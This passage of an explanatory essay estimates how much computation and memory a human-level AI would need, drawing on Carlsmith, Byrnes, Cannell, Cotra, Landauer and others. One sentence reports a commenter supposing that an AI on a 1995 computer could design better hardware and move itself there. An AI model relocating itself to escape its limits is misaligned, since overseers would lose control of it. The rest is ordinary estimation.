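| Misleading pictures, such as coins for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 | 9,400 |
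| Background texture, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoy blocks everywhere hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues hidden together | about 20 minutes | about 40 | about 9 times the original |

Rotating the game so that things fell sideways raised the time to about three minutes. In the hardest version, many players gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Some who finished said they had to memorise the game to do it. Their paths through it had become almost random.

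General assumptions helped players more than specific facts did. They lost more time when they could not tell which things were objects, or could not assume that similar things behave alike, than when they could not recognise a key or a spike. Infants also seem to acquire the more general assumptions first. They have a primitive notion of objects at about two months, begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months.

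The researchers gave a smaller game to a reinforcement learning program with built-in curiosity, to check that the altered games were not simply harder to see. The program needed about 4 million actions with or without the familiar pictures. People needed about 3,000 actions with the pictures and 6,500 without them, which is still about 600 times fewer than the program needed. Only the loss of visual similarity slowed the program, nearly doubling the actions it needed. The researchers attributed this to its type of network, which is built to treat similar patterns as meaning similar things.

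The experiment shows how valuable prior knowledge is, but not where it came from. At least some of it is learned, since nobody is born knowing that keys open doors. An AI could acquire the same assumptions by learning from other tasks first, as the players had done for decades. Assumptions can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, while a program acting at random found hidden rewards by chance and collected almost four times as much reward.

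### A program that expects objects and goals

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the opposite experiment by giving a program some of the assumptions that people bring to a game. The program, EMPA, has a built-in assumption that games contain classes of objects that may stand still, move at random, fly like missiles, or chase and avoid things. Another is that objects affect each other only on contact, in one of 14 ways such as destroying, teleporting or picking up. A third is that the player wins or loses when the number of some type of object reaches zero.

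EMPA treats each possible set of rules *θ* as a theory of the game and scores it by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*θ* | *s*, *a*) ∝ *p*(*s* | *θ*, *a*) × *p*(*θ*)

Here *s* is the sequence of game states EMPA has seen and *a* is the sequence of actions it has taken. EMPA starts with the same probability, *p*(*θ*), for every theory it can express. A theory gains probability when it predicts what happened. EMPA seeks out collisions between types of objects it has not yet seen touch, since these are the most informative. It uses the most probable theory to predict the results of its actions and searches for a plan that reaches a goal. If no goal is close, it rewards itself for reaching subgoals and for moving towards them.

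The researchers tested EMPA on 90 simple games, with 20 human players for each game. All players saw only coloured blocks, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. The measure of learning efficiency was

*κ* = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps has an efficiency score of 0.005, while winning only two levels in 250,000 steps gives a score about 1,600 times lower. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and did better than people on about two-thirds of them. DDQN, a standard reinforcement learning program without these assumptions, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while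 DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two and never finished the rest.

EMPA needed its methods of exploring and planning as well as its theories. When the researchers replaced its method of exploring with random exploration, or removed parts of its planner, it failed on many more games. This supports an earlier claim in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2016) that people adapt quickly to new goals because they already have a model of the world and can plan with it.

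"Human-level" in the title of the EMPA paper refers only to the speed of learning these games. The researchers had also made the problem much easier by writing the games in a special description language and having EMPA express its theories in a subset of it. They also gave the program a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to learn to see. With ten types of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games, but picking out one takes only about 125 bits of information. Tsividis and colleagues say it remains open whether the approach would work where a program's assumptions fit the world less closely.

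They suggest that a program might acquire such assumptions without programmers writing them by hand, either through simulated evolution or by practising on many tasks until it learns how to learn. They also note that people learn at least as much from others as from their own experience, whereas EMPA cannot learn by reading instructions or watching a skilled player.

### A few insights or a large stock of content?

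Adults also know a great deal that infants don't. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether intelligence depends mainly on a few good design ideas or on a large stock of detailed knowledge and skills. Yudkowsky argued that a few deep insights could make a huge difference, citing the modest changes in brain design that separate people from chimpanzees. He thought a small group might build an AI that quickly outgrew everything else.

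Hanson thought a mind gets most of its power from knowing many things. He defended the reasoning behind Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat believed computers learn slowly because they know so little, and would learn much faster once people had given them enough knowledge to start with. If so, no single insight would produce a human-level AI, and many groups would have to gather the knowledge it needs over time.

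Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, because in three days a simple design had surpassed what people had learned about Go over centuries. Hanson replied that researchers had often built simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, and that success at one board game was weak evidence about an AI able to do most jobs. Large language models have since partly supported both views. Their programs are short, as Yudkowsky would expect, and nobody writes their knowledge in by hand. But they need an enormous amount of human-produced content, and a great many parameters to store what they learn from it.

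### What each view predicts about size

If Byrnes and Cannell are right, a human-level AI could start as a compact learner with a small set of drives. It would need to store about as much as one person learns, and it could learn that from roughly one person's experience. A home computer might then be able to both train and run it, provided that the learning algorithm needs little computation. AlphaGo Zero's program was simple but learned very inefficiently, so a compact learner may not meet that condition.

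If Spelke and Marcus are right, the program would be somewhat longer, but it wouldn't necessarily need a larger computer. Built-in assumptions could greatly reduce the training needed, as they did for EMPA. Developers would first have to work out what to build in, and that would take most of the effort. If they had to repeat part of evolution's search, they might need a data centre, but only once, because anyone could then copy the result.

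Hanson's view is the least favourable to the home computer. An AI that needs the accumulated knowledge of many people needs a large memory or a way to look things up, and somebody has to gather and process that knowledge first. A home computer might run the finished model if the model compressed well, but it could hardly train one from scratch.

The compute needed to run a human-level AI depends much less on how much of human ability is learned. Inherited and learned abilities run on the same neurons, and an ability's origin doesn't determine how many operations those neurons perform each second.

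## How much computation does a brain do, in a second and in a lifetime?

The human brain is the only system everyone agrees can do human-level intellectual work, so most estimates of how much computation that work needs start with the brain. A computer that did all of a brain's calculations at the same speed should be able to do whatever the brain does. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes therefore treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on the compute needed to run a human-level AI.

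The most thorough estimate of this limit is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, who has a background in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the brain can, including learning new ones. His answer assumes that somebody has the right software, "which may be very hard to create". It also assumes enough memory and memory bandwidth to keep the processor busy, so he warns that his FLOP/s figures alone aren't enough to choose a computer.

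Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the work, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel. That many bricks would be enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

Some people expect AI to need much less computation than the brain, because evolution never selected for writing code or inventing technology. Others expect it to need much more for a long time, because evolution has refined the brain in ways that programmers will struggle to copy. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view and has limited sympathy for the first. He thinks human intelligence depends on some fine-tuned detail, but no more than a small team could work out by trial and error. He also thinks silicon may suit the brain's algorithm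 better than neurons do. In his view, the whole cerebellum, which has at least half of the brain's neurons, exists to compensate for how slowly neurons send signals.

### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to its synapses, where it makes the receiving neurons more or less likely to fire. What happens inside a neuron can affect the rest of the brain only through the signals the neuron sends. A model that reproduces those signals should therefore reproduce the neuron's contribution to thought, even if it leaves out most of the biology.

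The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith estimates that an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Many earlier estimates assumed ten or even a hundred spikes a second. His figures give

signals per second = (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵

The simplest models need about one FLOP to work out the effect of one signal on the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated:

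FLOP/s = (10¹³ to 10¹⁵) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷

He gets the same range by counting neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ of them, and modeling when a neuron fires takes between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The upper end covers the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail is unnecessary.

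A brain also learns, mostly by changing the strength of its synapses. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the computation for this fits within the same range, partly because many of these changes happen more slowly than spikes. He expects chemical signals and other kinds of communication to add little, since they tend to be slower, less precise or less common. These estimates depend on how much biological detail has to be modelled. Simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s by one estimate he cites, and 10⁴³ by another.

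### From the retina to the whole brain

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose function computers can already perform, measure how much computation they need to do it, and scale that up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres carry its output to the rest of the brain. About ten times a second, each fibre signals differences in light across one small patch of the image, or changes in light over time.

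*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) calculates that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina, which makes a million detections ten times a second, therefore takes 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec put it at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. His earlier estimate, recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, scaled by the number of neurons instead and came to 10¹³.

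Moravec's figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second. He acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons together without simulating each one.

The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, signal when something expected doesn't appear, and adjust to different lighting. Carlsmith estimates that artificial neural networks trained to predict its output would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a full retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. These networks don't reproduce everything the retina does, but they may also use far more arithmetic than necessary.

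Carlsmith also considered the visual cortex, physical limits on computing, and the speed of communication within the brain. The following ranges are based on figures in Open Philanthropy's summary.

| Method | How it works | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | Synapses × firing rate × FLOP per signal | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, Moravec's version | Cost of detecting edges and motion, scaled up 1,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
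| Retina, neural networks | Cost of predicting the retina's output, scaled up in the same way | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex | Cost of classifying ten images a second, adjusted for human accuracy and scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy | Most arithmetic that physics allows on the brain's 20 watts, with 8-bit numbers | about 10²¹ at most |
| Communication, one GPU | Christiano's comparison with a V100, a data-centre card | 10¹⁴ or less |
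| Communication, supercomputers | Brain's signal traffic × FLOP/s per unit of traffic in supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The visual cortex figures involve a lot of guesswork. A standard image classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle ten images a second, roughly the human rate. Carlsmith then had to guess how much of the visual cortex does this job and how much more arithmetic it would take to match human accuracy, and he calls those numbers "very made-up". The energy limit isn't strict, because physics sets a minimum energy only for erasing information, and in theory a computer could do a great deal of computation while erasing very little.

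He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% probability that the task requires more than 10²¹. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. But he finds the arguments for going below the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ stronger than those for going above it.

An RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If the brain's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, matching it would require twelve of these cards, or one card running at a twelfth of human speed. At 10¹⁷, it would require 1,200. The claim about a single gaming PC holds only if the true requirement is well below Carlsmith's central estimate.

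### How Byrnes gets to 10¹⁴

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of signals and reduces it in several steps, some much better supported than others.

| Change | Effect on the estimate | Support he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ synapses, not 10¹⁵ | Lowers the top of the range 10 times | Argued: the higher figure comes from an unexplained number in a talk, and from a calculation that rounded up repeatedly and overlooked how few synapses many neurons have |
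| Firing rate nearer 0.1 than 1 per second | Favours the bottom of the range | Argued briefly, from evidence in Carlsmith's report |
| 1 FLOP per signal, not up to 100 | Lowers the top of the range another 100 times | Partly argued: one published model reduces much of a neuron's work to simple logic |
| Write the brain's algorithm directly, without simulating neurons | Perhaps 100 times lower | Analogies for the direction of the change; he gives the size "without justification" |
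| Leave out smell and other senses an AI doesn't need | Slightly lower | Asserted |
| Choose a better design for doing science | Lower by an uncertain amount | Asserted, on the ground that people have evolved very little since science began |

The first three changes give a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Byrnes takes the top of it as his limit. He leaves out the unexplained factor of 100 as a safety margin. Applying it would lower the range to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s. He needs some margin because 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is slightly more than an RTX 4090's peak 32-bit rate, and real programs run slower than that.

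The published model is about dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives signals. If ten neighbouring synapses must receive signals together to set off a local spike in their branch, and any such spike can affect the whole cell, a program could represent each group of ten with a logical AND and combine the groups with an OR. This would take much less than one FLOP per signal. Byrnes suspects that dendrites also do other things, and neuroscientists still disagree about which of those matter.

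He explains the factor of 100 using the example of a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps, or it can simulate every transistor in the calculator's chip as it multiplies them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes far more computation. He makes the same point about the brain in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). Some groups of neurons produce a regular rhythm by passing activity round in a loop. Simulating thirty such neurons and their connections takes many operations, but a programmer could replace the group with a single sine function.

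In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, had a processor that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer tried to write an emulator (a program that imitates other hardware) that copied the console exactly, and in 2011 he was struggling to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Less exact emulators had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, though players sometimes saw slightly different pixels and some games needed special fixes. A program that simulated every transistor could not run *Pong*, a simple game from 1972, at full speed even on the fastest computer of 2011.

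The exact emulator's PC had 120 times the clock speed of the rough emulator's PC, which happens to be close to Byrnes's factor of 100. But the rough emulator still needed about eight times the clock speed of the console, so the example doesn't show that imitation can take less computation than the original. It is also unclear how much of the saving is still available to Byrnes, because one FLOP per signal ignores nearly everything inside the neuron and so already resembles the rough emulator more than the exact one. To save another factor of 100, programmers would have to replace whole groups of neurons with shorter calculations, as with the sine function, and nobody knows how much of the cortex would allow this.

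### One neuron as a deep network

David Beniaguev and colleagues found evidence that a single neuron may do far more computation than Byrnes assumes. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes of a simulated pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex, from its inputs. Accurate predictions required a network with five to eight layers. If every neuron in the brain needed a network like this, the total could come to about 10²¹ FLOP/s, according to Open Philanthropy's summary. That is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, and the total is equivalent to 12 million RTX 4090s.

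This figure is the computation needed for one way of imitating a neuron, and reproducing only what the neuron contributes to thinking may take far less. Similarly, a neural network trained to predict a pocket calculator's voltages would be much larger than a program that multiplies. Beniaguev and colleagues found that a much simpler network could imitate the simulated cell once they removed one kind of receptor from it. Neuroscientists don't yet know whether thinking depends on what that receptor adds, because they have no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally.

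Other critics count regular updates at each synapse, whereas Byrnes counts only spikes. One commenter under his post, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates a second to get 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The researcher David Dalrymple argued for about 1,000 FLOP per second for each synapse, or 10¹⁷ for 10¹⁴ synapses. Both results are within Carlsmith's range, but they would mean the brain does far more computation than a gaming PC can. A typical synapse receives a signal at most about once a second, so nearly all of the engineer's updates would happen when no signal was arriving.

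Byrnes replied to the engineer that a program needn't simulate each neuron separately. If the brain represents an idea by a scattered pattern of active neurons, a programmer could represent it by a serial number instead. The cortex contains small columns of about 100 closely connected neurons, and he suspects that a program could do everything a column does in a few steps.

### Sparse signals on a dense machine

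Jacob Cannell accepts Byrnes's figure of about 10¹⁴ signals per second but denies that an RTX 4090 could process them at its rated speed. Most neurons are silent at any moment, and each connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. The brain does little work where there is no signal, but a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, processing every entry, including the zeros.

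Cannell estimates that running the brain's network in this form would require processing 10¹⁵ connections, most of them zero, 100 times a second. That takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 600 RTX 4090s even at their faster 16-bit rate. A program could skip the zeros, but then it would have to fetch connection strengths from scattered places in memory. At one byte per signal, 10¹⁴ signals a second would need 100 times an RTX 4090's memory bandwidth. Cards usually avoid this problem by using each number they fetch for many calculations at once, for example to answer many users together, but a single AI thinking one thought at a time can't do that.

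Byrnes answered Cannell by comparing the brain with GPT-3. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and similar knowledge, a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, and the whole cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, then that tenth uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. Byrnes estimated that passing one piece of text forward and backward through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so he concluded that GPT-3 does ten times as much thinking per operation. Cannell corrected the GPT-3 figure to about 8 × 10¹¹ and estimated the brain's at between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹², which makes the two about equal.

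This comparison gives some support to Byrnes, because GPT-3 uses dense arithmetic and still needs no more computation than he estimates for the same part of the brain. However, it assumes that one pass through GPT-3 does as much as one human thought, and GPT-3 was far from human-level. Cannell's objection is strongest against a program that copies the brain's wiring. It would matter less for a new algorithm designed to suit graphics cards, which Byrnes expects programmers to write, but that algorithm doesn't exist yet, so nobody can measure its speed. How fast the card must read its memory also depends on how much a mind needs to store.

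### Could it take far less than a brain?

Eliezer Yudkowsky made his guesses about a 286 and a 1995 home computer in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo asked how much better algorithms could become on existing hardware, and mentioned an OpenAI finding of a 44-fold improvement over seven years. Yudkowsky thought people might need a hundred or a thousand years to come close to running a human-level AI on the 1995 computer. He allowed that an AI on the 286 might have less fine control of movement than a person.

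A good home computer of 1995 could do roughly 10⁸ instructions a second, a millionth of Byrnes's limit. Even after his factor of 100, programmers would still have to cut the computation by a factor of several thousand. Vision alone seems to rule out the 286. By Moravec's figures, the retina handles a million points ten times a second, and a typical 286 had only about ten million clock ticks a second, so a single operation on each point would leave no time for anything else. Byrnes found an objection of this kind convincing, and added that a 286 would be too slow to make up for its small memory by recomputing results whenever it needed them.

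A commenter under his post defended the 1995 computer differently, arguing that it could hold a description of a simple bacterium and of that organism's largest protein, so an AI on it might be able to design better hardware and move there. Such an AI would only need to be able to improve its situation, which is less demanding than doing a capable person's work at human speed.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a more moderate reason to think that the brain's total is far too high an estimate of what a human-level AI needs. In 2018 he pointed out that a computer with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess much better than any person. He thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that it wasn't clear how much better. He could imagine a mind the size of a crow's, designed for science and engineering, that outperformed people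 at both.

Byrnes checked the insect comparison. He guessed that a network for superhuman chess has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Counting operations gives a different picture. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program, needs more than 10¹⁰ FLOP to judge one position and looks at 1,600 positions before each move. At Carlsmith's rates, a bee's billion synapses do the equivalent of 10⁸ to 10¹¹ FLOP/s, so the computation for one move would take a bee's brain between about three minutes and two days. Chess has a smaller board than Go, and some chess programs use much less computation, so Christiano may still be right about chess. But a network with few parameters can still need a lot of computation. Chess also differs from science in having fixed rules and a clear winner.

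### A lifetime on one graphics card

An AI would have to learn before it could do any of this work. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s does about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP by the age of twenty. If training an AI required as much computation, an RTX 4090 at full speed would take about 24 years to do it.

In 2025 Byrnes went further and guessed that something like one gaming card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch as well as to run it, and that training would take 1,000 times less compute than it did for the LLMs of 2022. His example of human-level ability this time was founding a company and building it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. His comparison was GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in 2022 and which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

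| Training computation | FLOP | Time on one RTX 4090 at its peak 32-bit rate |
|---|---|---|
| A brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 20 years | 6.3 × 10²² | 24 years |
| One-thousandth of GPT-4's | 2 × 10²² | 8 years |
| One-thousandth of PaLM's | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1 year |
| A brain for 20 years, reduced by Byrnes's factor of 100 | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 3 months |

Using 16-bit matrix arithmetic would halve these times, and an RTX 5090 would cut them by a further fifth. In practice each run would take longer, because programs don't reach peak speed.

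Byrnes estimates that training on a single consumer card might take "many months". That would require the learner to use only a few per cent of the computation in the table's first row. His estimate for running an AI doesn't need the factor of 100, but his estimate for training one at home depends on a large part of it. The factor is plausible for the reasons he gives, but he has not shown that it is close to 100.

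Byrnes doubts that serious researchers would train on one card. He expects them to use at least ten H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, and to finish in perhaps a couple of weeks. Ten H100s can do about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so a thousandth of GPT-4's training would take them a little over three weeks at full speed. Ten H100s cost far more than a gaming PC, but a small company could buy or rent them, and Byrnes thinks governments would find it almost impossible to track such systems.

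To finish learning in weeks, the AI must also get through a childhood's worth of experience hundreds of times faster than a person does. Byrnes expects the speedup to come from faster chips, running many experiences in parallel, and skipping the time people spend on things other than learning. An AI that had to learn by handling real objects and talking with real people could not speed up its experience this way. But he thinks videos, books and virtual worlds could replace nearly all of that real-world experience.

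By these estimates, training a brain takes surprisingly little computation compared with using it. Raising a person to be an engineer at twenty takes about 20 times the computation that their brain does in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that the corresponding ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes says he has no good explanation for the difference and mostly attributes it to different algorithms. The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, and that people stop much sooner only because they die. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. Much of the gap comes from LLMs needing far more data.

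### One lifetime or all of evolution?

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might be developed, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated in several ways how much compute it would take to train such an AI, and called each estimate an anchor. Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* responds to one of them.

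Under the lifetime anchor, training an AI takes about as much computation as a person's brain does while the person grows up. Cotra multiplied Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, and got 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied this by about 1,000, to about 10²⁷ FLOP, because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains. An RTX 4090 would need about 380 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about 380,000 years to perform 10²⁷.

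The evolution anchor assumes that developers would have to repeat the search that produced the brain. Cotra supposed that about 10²¹ animals with nervous systems were alive at any time, each doing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, roughly as much as a tiny worm. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, or several hundred million years, that adds up to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷ before she adjusts the lower one. All those animals together did about 10¹⁰ times as much computation per second as one human brain, and they did it for 10⁷ times as long as a person takes to grow up. The lifetime anchor covers only what an individual learns, starting from the brain a newborn already has. The evolution anchor covers the trial and error that produced that brain's design, including the computation done by every animal that died without improving it.

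Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. It seemed to require models much more efficient than brains, but many artificial neural networks already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. It also implied that companies could probably have trained a transformative AI by 2019, but none had. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million then. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, had already taken 10²³ FLOP, and several companies could have afforded ten times as much or more.

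Byrnes answers that money can't buy an algorithm nobody has discovered. His argument assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that people will eventually understand it well enough to write it down. If so, we can't infer much about the new algorithm's data needs from those of today's networks. He does not claim to be certain of these assumptions, but if they hold, he thinks there is a more than 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million.

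He also rejects Cotra's penalty of 1,000. She based it partly on a comparison with other inventions, which tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times more energy to make than their natural counterparts. Byrnes thinks this counts the same inefficiency twice, since Carlsmith had already converted neurons into computer operations. He calculates that a computer doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use about 200 kilowatts, which is 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts, and thinks it makes no sense to multiply that by another 1,000. He expects the algorithm to need less computation than the brain once programmers have had a few years to write it efficiently.

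This is a good reply to the energy comparison, but it doesn't address every reason for a penalty. The first version of a new learning algorithm could be much worse than the brain's, and would then need more experience to reach the same ability. The lifetime anchor also covers only one training run. Byrnes expects developers to need only one or two full runs after many smaller experiments, as he believes happened with GPT-3, but those experiments would add to the total computation.

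He sets the evolution anchor aside because he expects people to design the learning algorithm, with help from neuroscience, much as they designed the algorithms that train today's networks. If Turing was right that experimenters can work faster than evolution, they might skip almost all of its search. But repeating even one part in a trillion of that search would take 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times the training compute of GPT-4.

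## Would what it knows fit in a home computer's memory?

Storing each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses as a one-byte parameter would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090 graphics card. Estimates of how much an adult has learned are far smaller, ranging from about 0.1 GB to 100 GB. Whether a mind would fit on a gaming PC depends on which of these amounts the computer has to store.

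### What people remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated the size of human memory from what people could remember, rather than from their synapses. According to Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took tests, often true/false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would help. In many experiments, a second group took the same test without having seen or heard the material. The difference between the groups' scores showed how much the first group had remembered rather than guessed.

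Landauer divided that amount by the time people had spent studying and got close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes, which is close to what Turing guessed his imitation game would need. Merkle thinks the figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten, and points out that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer stated the main limit in the title of a later paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

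Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reached a similar result from the speed of human behaviour. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and each letter carries only about 1 bit because English is predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded takes in one of 2⁶⁵ arrangements in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second. A record holder memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 18 bits per second. Someone who learned at 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would take in just under 4 GB. Adding the whole genome brings the total to about 5 GB.

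Some activities in their survey are faster, with reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and recognising objects at 30 to 50. But even 50 bits per second for a century comes to only 20 GB. A more serious difficulty, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, is that the rate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, so pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing. People might also absorb a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted, but learning that edges lie within a 40-degree range instead of 180 degrees takes only about 2 bits.

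These limits apply only to what comes in through the senses, but a mind can also store the results of its own thinking. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet from them AlphaGo Zero learned tens of millions of parameters by playing against itself. In theory it could work out good moves from the rules every time, but that would take far too long. A scientist's habits of thought may also take up more space than the lessons that led to them.

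### What synapses could hold

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a piece of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. In a few places, one neuron's output fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their size would show how imprecisely the brain sets them. In each pair, the two sizes were nearly identical. Since a synapse's size closely follows its strength, the researchers concluded that a synapse has at least 26 distinguishable strengths, enough to store 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

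At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold about 60 terabytes. Zheng and Meister use a similar figure and call it a vast overestimate, because most combinations of strengths wouldn't make a working brain. According to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, an ideal observer who could inspect every synapse might read the full amount, but a brain can use only what its neurons can store and reliably retrieve by firing. The paper also notes that a synapse's location can carry information, so counting only strengths can leave some out.

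The brain therefore seems to have room for about ten thousand times more than a person learns. Zheng and Meister think this leaves plenty of space for wasteful storage. Landauer speculated that the spare capacity makes human recall flexible and creative. If he was right, a computer that held only the useful content might remember as much as a person but think less well.

### From 10 GB to 100 GB

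Byrnes made his own estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starting from GPT-3. He guessed that its 700 GB of parameters would compress to 100 GB with little loss. He also guessed that the compressed model would contain 100 times as much knowledge of grammar, vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on as any person has, so a person's knowledge of these subjects would take about 1 GB. He thought that about a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold 10 GB or less. To fill 10 GB in 25 years, a person would have to store 100 bits every second, a rate that seemed to him, if anything, too high.

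He expected no surprises from the other nine-tenths of the cortex, because AI models that recognise speech, interpret images or control robots compress to less than a gigabyte each. A commenter objected that he was assuming what he had to prove, since GPT-3's size is a good guide only if GPT-3 already stored everything that human-level language requires.

Byrnes also had to explain why the brain would use 1,000 synapses for each bit. One reason is that hundreds of thousands of small patches in the visual cortex each have to learn separately to detect edges, while a program can apply one edge detector everywhere, as image-recognition networks do. This explanation covers only 18% of the cortex. For the rest, he suggested that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

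In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, an American savant who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books and recalled more than 95% of what testers asked him. At one megabyte per book, that is 9 GB. Byrnes thought efficient coding of the words would reduce it to about 3 GB, but Peek also memorised telephone directories, which are harder to compress. Nobody knows whether Peek stored words or something closer to pictures of the pages.

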